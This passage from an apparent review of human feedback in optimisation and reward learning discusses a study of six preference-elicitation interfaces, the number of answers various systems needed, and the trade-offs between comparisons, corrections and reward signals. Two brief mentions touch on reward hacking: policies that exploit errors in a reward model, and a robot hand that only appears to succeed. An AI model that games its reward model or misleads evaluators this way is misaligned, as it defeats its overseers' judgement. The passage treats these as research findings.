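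In an earlier trial on the running task, every pair of feedback types without corrections did better than either type alone. Adding corrections, the weakest type in that trial, reduced the benefit. The trial covered one task with four runs per combination, but it suggests that a system should choose which types to combine instead of averaging all of them. In interactive optimisation, the system could ask for a correction only when all its candidates are poor, and for comparisons once some are good.

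### Six interfaces and 360 people

Simulations cannot show how long people take to answer or whether they like the result. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, written in 2022, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested six interfaces with 360 people. Half the participants guided a program that summarised news articles, and half guided one that adjusted the colours of photographs. Each interface had 30 users per task.

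One interface showed a single result with a rating slider, and another showed a pair. The other four showed several results at once and asked for separate ratings, a strict ranking, a ranking with ties, or a ranking with ties and distances. The last of these combined ranking with rating by letting users leave gaps between results to show how much better one was than the next. Every interface also accepted "I don't know".

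Each person worked on three articles or photographs. The first four rounds showed nearly random results, then a Bayesian optimiser chose the settings. People could stop once they were satisfied; otherwise, the session ended after 20 rounds.

The single slider was slowest, as people needed more rounds with it than with pairs or several sliders. People took longer to judge a list than a pair, but Ou and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in time per result or number of rounds. Their detailed results show an exception for photographs, where people needed more rounds with pairs than when ranking with ties.

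In the text task, people who had to give a strict ranking answered "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could record ties. Some of them probably meant that the two results were equally good. A system that treats these answers as missing information would lose that judgement.

Ou and colleagues recommended the combined interface and said it produced significantly higher utility than all the others in both tasks. The table gives their estimates, relative to the combined interface, of satisfaction (from 0 to 100) and of the utility that the optimiser inferred.

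| Interface | Satisfaction, text | Satisfaction, photographs | Utility, text | Utility, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 69.3 | 58.2 | +0.23 | −0.17 |
| Several sliders | 55.8 | 60.7 | Not inferred | Not inferred |
| Strict ranking | 57.6 | 61.6 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Ranking with ties | 59.3 | 64.3 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Ranking with ties and distances | 64.7 | 60.1 | 0 | 0 |

The results for photographs support the claim about utility, but those for text do not. For text, the pairwise interface had significantly higher utility than the combined interface, and the other two ranking interfaces did not differ significantly from it. Users' own ratings for text also did not fully support the claim, since the combined interface was rated higher than the single slider but not higher than several sliders.

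These utilities are weak evidence for either side. Comparisons alone do not determine the zero point or scale of utility, so a higher utility under one interface does not necessarily mean a better summary.

The paper also reports that people were significantly more satisfied with lists than with pairs. Its statistics support this for photographs when people ranked with ties, but for text they show the reverse. Satisfaction with the combined interface did not differ significantly from satisfaction with pairs on either task.

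For summary length, where shorter was better, the paper again claims an advantage for the combined interface, but by its own estimates pairs and strict rankings produced slightly shorter summaries. Over the rounds, summaries got shorter across all the interfaces taken together, but their overlap with human-written summaries did not measurably improve.

The interfaces also used different optimisers. Both rating interfaces used ordinary Bayesian optimisation, pairwise comparison used EUBO, and ranking used an extended version of EUBO. Ou and colleagues checked that each optimiser beat random search on four mathematical functions, but this does not show that they were equally good. Some of the single slider's poor performance may therefore be due to its optimiser. The optimisers for pairs and rankings also discarded ties, which were one of the main kinds of feedback people gave.

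Pairs are sensible when quick answers matter. The combined interface is worth trying when each round takes a lot of time or money and people can look at several results at once. The study does not show that one interface is best, and a fairer test would use an optimiser that learns from ties and distances.

### Why some systems need tens of answers and others thousands

The number of answers varies even more between learning systems than between interfaces.

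| System and task | Answers | What the answers had to determine |
|---|---|---|
| Programming by Feedback, cart-pole | 2 | Weights for 9 features |
| Programming by Feedback, grid world | About 30 | Values of 25 squares |
| Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | 700 | A neural network |
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari games | 5,500 | A neural network that reads images |
| Metz and colleagues, simulated environments | 10,000 | A neural network with six layers |

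Most of the difference comes from the features. Designers chose them by hand in the early systems, but a neural network has to learn them from the answers. The network that Metz and colleagues used has well over 100,000 adjustable numbers. It needs many examples to avoid learning accidental patterns, though not one for each number.

A policy with many parameters does not necessarily need many answers from the expert. Programming by Feedback needed only 15 answers for its 210-parameter bicycle controller, because the answers had to determine only the utility function. A large policy can still increase the number of answers indirectly, because it can produce many kinds of behaviour, including some that exploit errors in a reward model, and people then have to judge the new behaviour.

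Early systems also chose their queries more carefully, which is practical when the expert watches long runs and gives few answers. Christiano and colleagues' selection rule sometimes did worse than random choice, and Metz and colleagues did not choose queries during training, since they collected every answer beforehand. The goals also differed, because an early system could stop once it had found one good program, while a reward model has to score everything an agent does as it learns.

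Many of the low counts look better than they are because they come from simulated experts. Real people get bored and may care about things the features leave out. A count of 15 from a simulated expert is therefore best read as what is possible when the designer has chosen the right features.

The counts are also a poor measure of effort. At four seconds each, 700 comparisons of short clips take about 47 minutes, while fifteen runs of five minutes each would take 75. A designer who wants to save the expert's time should measure the minutes spent watching and judging rather than the number of answers.

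### Choosing what to ask for

The table collects the evidence on the three main kinds of feedback. Human reward signals include key presses during a task and ratings of finished results.

| | Comparison | Correction | Human reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise needed | Recognising the better result. People who compared city distances made 17% errors, against 46% for those who estimated them (Shah and colleagues). | Knowing what to change and how. Users found a robot's path harder to correct in a simulator than by moving the arm (Jain and colleagues). | Keeping a steady standard. People rated the same move +9.8 or −18.3 depending on the dog's earlier behaviour (MacGlashan and colleagues). |
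| Effort per answer | Three to five seconds for short clips (Christiano and colleagues), but much more for long runs. | Higher. Students spent 5.5 minutes per task on about three re-rankings and two corrections (Jain and colleagues). | One key press, but the expert has to keep watching (Knox and Stone). Rating a finished run requires one viewing, not two. |
| Information gained | At most one bit for a pair, and none about whether both results are bad. | A better candidate as well as a comparison. It helps even when all the system's proposals are poor (Jain and colleagues). | Up to 1.58 bits with three ratings, but only about the behaviour she has just seen. |
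| Typical error | Guessing on close pairs, or preferring a result that only looks better, such as the hovering robot hand. | Changing something by accident, such as tilting the mug while lowering it (Losey and colleagues). | Shifting standards, and signals that arrive after the action has passed (Knox and Stone). |
| Suitable tasks | Results that are easy to recognise but hard to produce, such as backflips (Christiano and colleagues). | Attempts that a person can visibly improve, such as the path of a robot arm (Jain and colleagues). | Tasks with quick, visible actions and few practice attempts, such as the first games of Tetris (Knox and Stone). |
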